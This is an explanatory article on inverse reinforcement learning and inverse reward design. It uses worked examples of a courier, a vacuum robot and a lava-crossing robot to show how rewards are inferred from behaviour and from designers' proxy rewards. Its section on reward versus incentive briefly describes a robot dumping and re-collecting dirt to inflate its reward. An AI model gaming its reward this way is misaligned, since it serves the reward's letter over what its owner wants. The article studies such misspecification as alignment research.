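# Inverse reward design and the limits of inferring rewards from behaviour

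## What does it mean to infer a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour, whether the agent is a person, an animal or a machine. The answer is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and the observer treats the agent as trying to accumulate those numbers. Economists, neuroscientists and roboticists work on versions of the problem. AI safety researchers took it up because people often find it easier to show a machine what they want than to write it down. The later idea of inverse reward design (IRD) extends this approach to reward functions that people write. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as one more observation about what its designer wants.

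Suppose a courier walks every morning from a station to an office. One route cuts across a park and covers four squares of the map, two of them muddy. The other follows the road around the park and covers six squares, all dry. She takes the road. Most people would conclude that she dislikes mud. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an attempt to work out how strongly her choice supports that conclusion and what assumptions the conclusion depends on.

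### From rewards to behaviour and back

The courier's situation is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (the squares of the map) and a set of actions (a step in each direction). A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, a step east on the road always takes her one square east, while in mud she might slip and stay where she is one time in ten. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on her current square and step, not on how she got there. The MDP also has a starting state, a reward function and a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

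A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Planning means finding the policy with the highest expected return. Most planning methods use Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

Observers usually describe each state and action by a few features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, rather than guess a separate number for every square. Abbeel and Ng built the method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) on this assumption. Their motivating case was driving, where a driver trades off several things that matter and the observer doesn't know the weights. The assumption is convenient because, as Gleave and Toyer explain in *A Primer on Maximum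 Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), expected return becomes the weights multiplied by the expected feature counts. Two policies with the same expected feature counts therefore earn the same expected return whatever the weights are. The assumption also restricts the form the reward can take, and later methods such as the one in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011) drop it.

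Two features are enough to describe the courier's reward. Each square gives a reward of −1, and each muddy square gives a further −w. If we ignore slips and don't discount, because the walk is so short, the park has a return of −4 − 2w and the road has a return of −6, so the road is better whenever w is greater than 1.

Planning starts with a reward and finds the best route. If w = 2, for example, the best route is the road. IRL starts with the route and infers the reward. If the courier takes the road and plans perfectly, w must be at least 1, but it could be 1.5 or 50, since several rewards usually fit the same behaviour. In practice, IRL also involves planning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an outer loop that searches over candidate rewards and an inner loop that solves the planning problem for each candidate and compares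 the result with the data. IRL therefore takes a lot of computation, because the search requires solving a long series of planning problems, and even one can be hard when there are many states.

### Reward, incentive, goal and preference

"The reward" and "what the agent wants" are different things, though they are easily confused. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The reward used in training is the rule in the code, such as one point for each gram of dirt the robot sucks up, while the owner wants a clean floor.

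The incentive is whatever behaviour gets the most reward for a particular robot in a particular house. If a robot rewarded for collecting dirt can empty its own bag, it gets the most reward by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. If the bag is welded shut, the incentive changes even though the reward function stays the same. An incentive depends on the transition function, the discount factor and the available actions as much as on the reward function.

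The trained robot may pursue a goal that matches neither the points in the code nor the owner's wish, though for months the goal may look like both. Training only shapes behaviour in the situations that come up during training. A robot that never happened to open its bag may have learned to head for the corner by the front door, where the dirt usually was, and may keep going there after the owner moves the doormat.

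An IRL algorithm returns a reward function under which the observed behaviour would make sense, given the MDP and an assumption about how the agent decides. Calling that function the agent's goal or a person's preference requires a further inference. Suppose the courier's employer docks her pay for muddy parcels. A mud penalty then predicts her weekday walks very well, but on Saturdays she walks through the muddy park. The penalty is real, but it comes from the terms of her job. An observer who included wages in the reward function would find this out, while one who included only squares and mud would conclude that she dislikes mud.

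### Where the problem came from

Economists inferred preferences from choices long before machine learning. They call the idea revealed preference, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate IRL to it directly. IRL also has roots in control engineering. Rawat and John Rust trace these to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether, for a given linear control system, there is an objective that would make it optimal. That question grew into the field of inverse optimal control. In 1973, Daniel McFadden showed how to estimate preferences from one-off choices that look partly random, and in 1987 Rust extended the approach to sequences of choices, where each decision changes the later options. Econometricians call the result dynamic discrete choice.

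Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem for machine learning. The observer has a model of the environment and measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and of what the agent senses, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. The first algorithms came from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and encountered a problem they called degeneracy, which is that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. To choose from the set, Ng and Russell picked the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives.

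The rule that a demonstration must score higher than every alternative by a clear margin suits a flawless demonstrator. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes bad, and that the chosen features always miss something the demonstrator cared about. The rule makes little sense under those conditions, so they changed the assumption about how the agent decides.

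### Three models of how an agent decides

Every IRL method needs a behaviour model, which is the assumed relation between a reward function and the behaviour it produces. Skalse and Abate consider three such models standard.

The oldest assumption is that the agent is optimal, so it only takes actions with the highest Q\*. Under this assumption, a few odd choices can distort the inferred reward. Suppose that over ten mornings the courier takes the road eight times and the park twice. A perfect planner with w above 1 never enters the park, and one with w below 1 never takes the road. We would have to infer that w is exactly 1, where the routes tie, even though two odd mornings are too little evidence for such a precise estimate.

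Under Boltzmann rationality the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, b)), summed over all actions b

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent picks actions at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches optimality. At any positive β, the agent can take any action but is more likely to take better ones, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) brought this model into IRL.

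The third model is maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart introduced. The agent maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness. At each step, the bonus is α times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy again has the exponential form, with 1/α in place of β, but it uses a "soft" version of Q, in which the value of a future state includes the bonuses still to come. "Causal" means that the bonus counts only the randomness of the agent's own actions, given what it knows at the time. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. Gleave and Toyer show that the ordinary entropy of the whole trajectory would also include the environment's randomness, and so would favour gambles for no good reason.

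The Boltzmann and causal-entropy models coincide for a single choice between two complete routes, but differ when one choice follows another. For example, a walker might face two gates, where the left gate opens onto one path, the right gate opens onto a fork with two paths, and all three paths are equally good. A Boltzmann-rational walker sees two gates of equal value and is equally likely to choose either, so the left path gets half the traffic and each right-hand path gets a quarter. A maximum-causal-entropy walker gives each path a third, because the fork makes the right gate worth more. An observer who sees half the traffic on the left path and a quarter on each right-hand path would therefore conclude under the first model that all three paths are equally good, and under the second that the left one is better by about 0.69α. Rawat and Rust treat the Boltzmann pattern as a defect of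 methods based on that model, but which model better describes actual walkers is an empirical question.

The randomness can also be interpreted in two ways, as error or as the effect of something the observer cannot see. Econometricians take the second view. They assume that the agent always chooses perfectly but uses information the observer lacks, such as whether it rained on the courier's route last night. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the hidden influences follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy weight α is 1, then any given reward function produces the same policy and the same distribution over observed trajectories under both interpretations. Even unlimited logged behaviour therefore cannot show whether the courier sometimes errs or sometimes acts on hidden information.

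### How one choice shifts a belief

With a behaviour model in hand, inference can follow Bayes' rule. For a reward function R and observed behaviour D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

After we see the behaviour, the probability that R is the reward (the posterior) is proportional to how probable the behaviour would be if R were the reward (the likelihood) times how plausible R was beforehand (the prior).

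Suppose the courier either does not mind mud (w = 0) or minds it a good deal (w = 2), and the observer starts at even odds. The road's return exceeds the park's by 2w − 2. Under the Boltzmann model, which needs only this difference, the probability that she takes the road is

P(road | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2w − 2)))

With β = 1, this is 0.88 if she minds mud and 0.12 if she does not. Seeing her take the road one morning therefore raises the observer's confidence that she minds mud from 50% to 88%, and seeing her take it a second morning raises that to 98%. An observer who started at 10% would reach only 45% after the first morning.

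How far the courier's behaviour shifts the observer's belief depends heavily on the rationality parameter β, which someone has to supply. With β = 0.1, the observer assumes she walks almost at random, and the same morning's behaviour raises the belief only from 50% to 55%. With β = 5, it raises the belief to 99.995%.

Real problems have far more than two candidate rewards, too many to sum over. Ramachandran and Amir instead took a long random walk through the space of reward functions, set up so that the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited rewards then estimates the posterior mean. They also showed how to put knowledge into the prior. For example, if most states probably have negligible reward, the prior can have a sharp peak at zero. With such a prior and a perfect demonstrator, the single most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's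 algorithm would have chosen. In tests on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, their method came closer to the true reward than that algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. The tests used two deliberately imperfect demonstrators, one that had stopped learning early and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Both were simulated, so the tests provide little evidence about people.

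Maximum causal entropy IRL usually gives a single best estimate of the reward weights rather than a probability distribution over them. It finds the most random policy whose expected feature counts equal the demonstrator's. This optimisation has one multiplier per feature, and the multipliers are the reward weights. The procedure starts from some weights, computes the policy they imply, shifts the weights by a fraction of the gap between that policy's feature counts and the observed ones, and repeats until the gap closes. The courier who took the road on eight mornings and the park on two crossed an average of 0.4 muddy squares a day. With α = 1 and the penalty per step fixed at 1, the model matches that average at w ≈ 1.69. Maximising the likelihood of her ten choices gives the same weight, and Rawat and Rust show that the two procedures agree in general when the reward is a weighted sum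 of features.

The single estimate is attractive because it can be computed for larger problems. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple settings such as small, discrete MDPs, whereas methods built on causal entropy had worked on simulated robots with continuous movements. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a much larger version of the courier problem. A team working on Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24% on the team's measure of route quality.

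### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

A machine that only has to do what the courier does could learn her policy directly, such as turning left at the station, without inferring a reward. This kind of imitation doesn't require assuming that she is good at anything. The reason to infer a reward is that a policy is tied to its surroundings. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward still applies. If the road is closed for repairs, "turn left" is no help, but a planner that uses the reward, including its penalty for mud, can find another way.

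Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues. A simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to walk by imitation failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs. An ant that trained on a reward inferred by IRL developed a new, crawling gait. Economists also want to predict behaviour under new conditions, such as a change in policy. Denmark had long taxed new cars very heavily, so there was little past variation from which to predict the effect of a lower tax. A model of what car buyers value could at least be run under untried tax rates.

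Transfer requires a more accurate estimate than imitation does. Suppose that the courier's true w is 5 and the observer estimates it as 1.2. In the original town the error is harmless, because the road is the better route under either value. In a town where the dry route takes eight squares instead of six, the estimate puts the cost of the park at 6.4 and the road at 8, so a planner that uses it sends her through the park. Under her true w the park costs 14, so she loses 6 units of value. (The value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one is called regret.) Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is for imitation. On the task that the expert demonstrated, their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

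A second reason to infer a reward is to do better than the demonstrator. If the courier's two park mornings were lapses, a planner with w = 1.69 improves on her choices by taking the road all ten times and sparing her the mud. If the park was dry on those two mornings, the same planner overrides good decisions and makes her walk further. By Kang's equivalence, the behaviour fits both explanations equally well, so improving on someone requires information from outside the trajectories about which of their deviations were mistakes.

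Sometimes researchers want to know the reward itself. Biologists use IRL to study animals, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest that a poker program could learn what an opponent values, including a sentimental fondness for certain hands. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) studies a neuroscience task in which the subject catches fireflies in virtual reality. The method assumes that the subject roughly understands the task but may be wrong about its details, and it infers those mistaken beliefs from the subject's movements. Its first tests used simulated agents.

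Skalse and Abate distinguish between inferring preferences to imitate an agent and inferring them to understand it. For imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help the learner, but understanding an agent requires finding its real preferences. An observer who infers w = 1.2 for a courier whose true value is 5 may predict every step of her morning walk and still underestimate how much she minds the mud by a factor of about four.

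## How does inverse reward design read a designer's reward function?

The courier never states what she values, so an observer has to infer it from her walks. Robot designers do try to state what they want when they write a reward function, but they write it with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a designer who thinks only of clean roads when she writes a driving reward. The car drives as she intended on clean roads but too fast on snowy ones.

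The reward function the designer wrote is a proxy reward, and the true reward captures what she actually wants. The two lead to the same driving on clean roads, so she had no occasion to notice the difference. Inverse reward design (IRD) interprets the proxy in light of the environment she wrote it for.

### The designer's problem

To use a proxy as evidence, a robot needs a model of how the designer chose it. That model goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009). They posed the problem in evolutionary terms, asking which reward function a learning agent should be born with, given a range of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole life. They defined the best reward function as the one with the highest expected fitness, and showed that it need not closely resemble the fitness function.

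In one experiment, a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but the animal could not eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Some produced more fitness than any reward based on fitness alone, and all of these penalised thirst. Someone who took such a reward function at face value would conclude that water mattered for its own sake, but the penalty was there only because it helped this particular learner to eat.

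In that experiment the agent is the limited party, and an exhaustive search picks its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the set-up but make the designer the limited party, since people make mistakes when they write reward functions. Their reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward, which the designer knows only implicitly;
- the training environment, which is an MDP without a reward function;
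- the set of proxy rewards that she could write;
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory (each complete path through the environment) for an agent that receives a given proxy.

The designer's task is to pick the proxy reward whose resulting behaviour in the training environment earns the most true reward. In the inverse problem, the robot knows which proxy she picked but not the true reward, and it must infer which of a set of candidate true rewards she probably had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that this set can differ from the set of proxies.

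Inverse reward design connects the two problems by assuming that a designer is more likely to write a proxy when the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores higher under the true reward. This assumption doesn't cover how the proxy performs in other environments.

This is a fair description of how people write reward functions in practice, which is largely by trial and error. They propose a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and revise the reward. Language models now do much the same. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which also uses the abbreviation IRD, compares methods in which a language model writes the reward as a short program and improves it over several rounds. Most of these programs are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

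However, these methods select rewards by a score, which can miss what the person wanted. *RDA* (2026) includes the score in its version of the reward design problem, as a function that rates behaviour against an instruction. On simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of the 67 policies the loop produced earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the paper's authors rated videos of the policies and judged all nine unnatural. A robot that applied inverse reward design to rewards selected this way would learn what the score favours, and what people want only as far as the score tracks it.

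*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) argues that direct orders are often worse evidence than a proxy reward function. Nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints motor by motor, and a clumsy order may ask for an action that is not the best one under any reward weights. A robot that infers weights and then acts on them would never carry out such an order. A reward function avoids this problem because some behaviour is always best under it. The designer also has to get the incentives right for only one environment, which is much easier than getting them right for every situation the robot might meet.

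### From a proxy to a posterior

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and write a trajectory's reward as w·φ, the weights times its feature counts. Let φ stand for the feature counts that the agent produces, on average, when it follows the designer's proxy in the training environment. If the true weights are w, the probability that she writes this proxy is

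P(proxy | w) = exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ′), summed over every proxy she could have written, where φ′ is the feature count that each one produces

Inverse reward design uses the same Boltzmann model, but the designer chooses among proxy rewards instead of routes. The rationality parameter β now describes her skill at writing rewards. Her errors are random in this model, so a designer who reliably forgets the same kind of thing would need a different model, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

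The agent can be noisy too. The agent model in *Inverse Reward Design* comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), where the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The designer therefore expects the robot to usually, but not always, do what her proxy favours.

The numbers in the proxy appear nowhere in the formula. They matter only through φ, the behaviour that they cause in training.

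Suppose a designer wants a robot to cross a piece of ground that has cells of dirt and grass, and that a reward function has three weights, for dirt, grass and lava in that order. In the training environment, route A crosses four dirt cells and route B crosses two grass cells. Neither touches lava. To keep the sums short, suppose that she can write just two proxies, one that leads to each route, and that the robot follows its proxy exactly. She writes the one that leads to A, so φ = (4, 0, 0). (A noisy robot that took A 88% of the time would give φ = (3.52, 0.24, 0) instead.)

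The robot has four candidates for the true reward and initially considers them equally likely. The calculation below uses β = 1.

| Candidate true weights | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of the proxy for A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = (−1, −3, 0) | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| w₂ = (−1, −3, −10) | −4 | −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| w₃ = (−1, −1, 0) | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| w₄ = (−1, −1, −10) | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

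For example, the probability for w₁ is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.88. The four probabilities add up to 2, so dividing each by 2 gives the posterior.

The proxy raises the robot's belief that grass is three times as bad as dirt from 50% to 88%. The robot's belief that lava is terrible stays at 50%, because w₁ and w₂ assign the same rewards to everything in the training environment and the proxy therefore provides no evidence about lava.

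That holds whatever reward the proxy gives lava. The designer may have written 0 because she never thought of lava, but −10 or even +10 would have led the robot along the same route in training. A robot that takes the proxy literally treats the 0 as permission to cross lava, while one that uses IRD treats the number as unreliable. Whether the robot stays off the lava depends on how it plans with its posterior. More training environments could reduce the uncertainty, and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) adapts the likelihood to a designer who writes a separate proxy for each environment.

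### Reading between the lines

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this inference with the way people understand each other. If Alice says that some of the students passed the exam, Bob concludes that not all of them did, even though her sentence would still be true if they had. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) gives one explanation, that Bob considers what else Alice could have said and reasons that she would have said "all" if everyone had passed. Linguists call this kind of interpretation pragmatic.

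Probabilistic models of how people interpret language in context have three layers. A literal listener takes words at their dictionary meaning, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener infers what the speaker meant from that choice. In inverse reward design, the literal listener corresponds to an agent that optimises the proxy reward as written, the speaker corresponds to the designer who writes the proxy for such an agent, and the pragmatic listener corresponds to the robot that infers the true reward.

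However, an omission is informative in only one of the two cases. Bob can draw a firm conclusion from Alice's failure to say "all" because "all" would have left a literal listener with a different belief. The robot makes the same comparison with unspoken alternatives, but it can conclude nothing from the designer's failure to penalise lava because the penalty would not have changed what the robot did in training.

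A speaker also wants to inform someone, whereas the designer in IRD only wants the robot to behave well. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) models both motives with a maze in which a designer places keys on trays and a user has to guess which door each key unlocks. The literal designer puts a key on a tray near its door. The pragmatic designer also considers how well the placement will help the user guess, and the pragmatic user assumes the designer is pragmatic.

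IRD's designer is closer to the first kind. Suppose she knows the robot will use IRD and adds a lava penalty only to tell it, "I know there is no lava here, but keep off it anyway." The penalty has no effect on φ, so it doesn't change the likelihood, and IRD misses the message. This is odd for a method that is supposed to infer what she meant. Avoiding it would require a model in which she chooses the reward function partly to communicate with the robot.

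*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) raises a similar objection to the linguistic models. It argues that a speaker who thinks only of a literal-minded hearer is naive, and that such a model would suit only a language in which all meaning is literal. Reward functions have mostly been such a language. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents optimise what their designers write, and designers learn to write for them, so the naive designer is a reasonable model of someone who wrote her proxy for an ordinary agent. The model becomes less accurate as designers come to expect robots to interpret what they write.

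### What the normalising term does

The numerator exp(β w·φ) is easy to compute once the robot has planned with the proxy and obtained φ. In the example, though, Route A has a reward of −4 under all four candidates, so their numerators are identical and a robot that ignored Z would leave each at 25%. All the information about grass comes from Z, which includes the reward of the route the designer passed over.

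Z also stops the inference from favouring a reward function just because it gives every route a high reward. Suppose both routes began with the same five extra dirt cells. A candidate with a smaller penalty for dirt would then give both routes a higher reward than other candidates do. But the extra cells multiply the numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels, so the posterior doesn't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any constant shift of the features.

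Z is a sum over the proxies that the designer could have written, so the robot's inference depends on which proxies it thinks were available. If one available proxy leads to A and three lead to B, the designer's choice looks more deliberate, and the belief that grass is worse than dirt rises to 94%. If three lead to A and one to B, it rises to only 77%. In the full model, the proxies are all possible weight vectors, so the inference depends on how much of the space of weight vectors leads to each kind of behaviour.

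The same issue comes up with most kinds of human feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and proxy rewards as choices from a set of options, with a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. For instance, a person who switches a robot off instead of doing nothing has chosen a robot that stops over one that carries on. For a proxy reward, the behaviour is what the agent does when it follows the proxy. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options aren't listed, the robot may assume the wrong set and draw worse conclusions.

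If the designer chooses perfectly, this version of the model becomes a set of constraints requiring the chosen proxy to do at least as well as every alternative under the true reward. In the example, this rules out w₃ and w₄ and leaves w₁ and w₂ at 50% each, and the uncertainty about lava does not change.

### Two ways around the calculation

Z has two terms when there are two proxies, but with continuous weights it becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies. Finding each proxy's feature count requires solving a planning problem.

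Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual way to avoid computing a difficult normalising constant, does not help here. Ramachandran and Amir used a method of this type for Bayesian IRL, a random walk over candidate rewards. Whether the walk moves from one candidate to another depends on the ratio of their posterior probabilities, so any constant they share cancels out. Z(w) does not cancel, because it differs from candidate to candidate. In *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006) call distributions with an extra normalising term of this kind "doubly intractable" and present a sampling algorithm for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead used two approximations that need less computation.

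The first replaces the integral with a finite sample of N proxies:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + exp(β w·φ₁) + … + exp(β w·φ_N)

Here φ₁ to φ_N are the feature counts that the sampled proxies produce. The robot computes them once and reuses them for every candidate. The first term adds φ_w, the feature count the robot gets by planning with the candidate w itself, which requires solving one new planning problem per candidate. (The formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017 leaves β out of this term, and the 2021 thesis restores it.) They found by experiment that including φ_w helped. Hadfield-Menell suggests this is because the largest term tends to dominate a sum of exponentials, and no achievable behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour that is optimal for w.

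The extra term helps when the sample is unlucky. Suppose the robot draws a single proxy in the grass example, and that proxy leads to A. Without the extra term, Ẑ equals the numerator for every candidate, so the robot learns nothing about grass. With the term, the estimates for w₃ and w₄ also include route B, which is the better route under those weights. The robot then assigns an 81% probability to grass being worse than dirt, compared with 88% under the exact calculation.

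The second approximation replaces the integral over proxies with one over trajectories:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

where φ(ξ) is the feature count of trajectory ξ. With this substitution, the likelihood becomes the one that maximum entropy IRL would assign to β demonstrations whose average feature counts are φ. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, notes what it would do there, pretends that an expert demonstrated this β times, and runs ordinary IRL on the imaginary demonstrations. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it imagines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find it unsurprising that this works as an approximation, since on their account a proxy is only a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

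In the grass example at β = 1, the second method gives the same posterior as the table, because there is one proxy for each trajectory. The two can differ when β is larger. Suppose β = 10, and compare w₁ with a new candidate, (−1, −10, 0), under which grass is ten times as bad as dirt. A designer this skilled would almost certainly write the proxy for A under either candidate, so exact IRD leaves them equally likely. The approximation uses ten imaginary demonstrations of route A. Under w₁ the imaginary expert takes A only 88% of the time, so ten in a row have a probability of about 28%, while under the new candidate they are almost certain. The probability of the new candidate therefore rises from 50% to 78%. So a high β, which represents the designer's skill at choosing in exact IRD, becomes evidence in the approximation that she feels strongly about grass.

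## Does inverse reward design prevent harm from a badly specified reward?

After training, the robot in the grass example assigns an 88% probability to grass being worse than dirt, and equal probabilities to lava being terrible and lava being harmless. This uncertainty can prevent harm only if the planner uses it, which the most obvious planning method doesn't do.

### Why the average discards the uncertainty

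Suppose the designer now sends the robot to a site with two routes to its target. The short route crosses one dirt cell and one lava cell, and the long route crosses seven dirt cells. All four candidate rewards give dirt −1 and neither route touches grass, so which route scores higher depends only on the lava weight.

| Route | Reward if lava is 0 | Reward if lava is −10 | Expected reward | Worst case |
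|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (1 dirt, 1 lava) | −1 | −11 | −6 | −11 |
| Long (7 dirt) | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, because an expected reward of −6 is better than −7. A route's reward is a weighted sum of its feature counts, so its expected reward is the same sum computed with the average weights. The robot could therefore replace its posterior with the single reward function (−1, −2.76, −5) and take the same route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues rejected this way of planning because it ignores the uncertainty in the posterior.

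Averaging can still lead the robot to avoid lava. If lava had a reward of −100 instead of −10 under the severe candidates, the short route would have an expected reward of −51 and the robot would go round. But averaging treats a certain loss of 5 the same as an even chance of losing 0 or 10.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weight vectors w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and choose the trajectory that does best under the worst of them. In the example this compares −11 with −7, so the robot takes the long route. The rule comes in two versions:

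Whole trajectory: choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

Each time step: choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

The first version picks one worst reward function for the entire trajectory, while the second picks a new one at every step and so is at least as pessimistic. Suppose a third route crosses one grass cell and one lava cell, and the robot's sample contains only w₁, under which grass is bad and lava harmless, and w₄, under which grass is mild and lava terrible. The route scores −3 under w₁ and −11 under w₄, so its whole-trajectory worst case is −11. The per-step rule takes the grass penalty from w₁ and the lava penalty from w₄, which gives −13, the same score the route would get under w₂, the candidate missing from the sample.

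In a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the per-step rule was substantially more robust than the whole-trajectory rule. They suspect that the difference comes from their approximate inference. For each terrain, the per-step rule needs only one sampled vector that gets the worst case right, while the whole-trajectory rule needs a single vector that gets every terrain right. The per-step rule is also easier to compute, since it leaves an ordinary MDP with a pessimistic reward in each state.

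A milder option is to subtract a penalty for variance from the mean reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) implements both this and the per-step minimum. The lava cell has a mean reward of −5 and a variance of 25, so any penalty above 0.04 per unit of variance keeps the robot on the long route.

### Compared with what?

Unlike averaging, the worst-case rule can choose a different route when the baseline for measuring reward changes. Suppose the robot measures every reward relative to the short route. That route then scores 0 whatever lava is worth. The long route scores −6 if lava is harmless, because it crosses six more dirt cells, and +4 if lava is terrible. Its worst case of −6 is lower than the short route's 0, so the cautious robot takes the short route across the lava.

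The world and the posterior haven't changed, and an expectation maximiser would be unaffected because the same average is subtracted from both routes. The worst case changes because the reference route's reward depends on the candidate, so 1 is subtracted under one candidate and 11 under another. Increasing the severe lava penalty doesn't help either. If it were −100, the long route would score −6 or +94 relative to the short one, so its worst case would still be −6. A worst-case planner with this reference point would cross lava that an expectation maximiser would avoid.

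Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, the planner chooses whichever option serves as the zero point unless some alternative beats it under every weight vector in the sample. Where zero falls usually depends on an arbitrary choice about how to encode the features. The posterior can't determine the zero point, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's features leaves the posterior unchanged.

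They tried three reference points. The first sets the features of the robot's starting state to zero. Staying put then scores zero under every candidate, so the robot tends to do that when its estimates vary a lot. The second subtracts the average feature counts from training, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to its behaviour in training. The third subtracts log Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)), summed over all trajectories, which roughly measures how much reward is available under each candidate.

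The table applies several reference points to the two routes. For the last row, it assumes that these are the only routes available.

| Reference point | Worst case, short route | Worst case, long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11 | −7 | Long |
| Short route | 0 | −6 | Short |
| Long route | −4 | 0 | Long |
| Training behaviour (4 dirt cells) | −7 | −3 | Long |
| Log of summed exponentials | −4.0 | −6.0 | Short |

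The robot's choice to cross the lava in the last row is defensible. The logarithm is close to the reward of the best available route, so the rule comes close to minimising the largest possible regret. Crossing the lava earns at most 4 less reward than the best route, and going round earns at most 6 less. If the severe penalty were −100, the robot would take the long route under the same rule. Someone who finds its choice unacceptable at −10 probably thinks the true penalty could be much worse.

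In the preliminary comparison, the training reference point did best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and the robot could usually find a familiar type of path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice of reference point to vary with the situation. The training reference point works here because the training behaviour includes no lava, so any uncertainty about lava counts against entering it. In a building where the familiar corridor is on fire, the same reference point would lead the robot to favour that corridor.

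*Be Considerate* (2021) uses the starting state differently, to discourage an agent from harming others who act after it. The agent is unsure which value function V describes the others' prospects, so its reward includes the term

Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the initial state and s′ is the state in which the agent finishes. The agent loses reward for leaving the others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing for leaving them better off. Because the cap applies to each V separately, a gain under one possibility cannot make up for a loss under another. The sum is an ordinary average, yet the agent's uncertainty still affects what it does.

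### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a simulated gridworld called Lavaland, where the robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. One robot took the proxy literally. The others used IRD, each with one of the two approximations to Z, and planned for the worst case.

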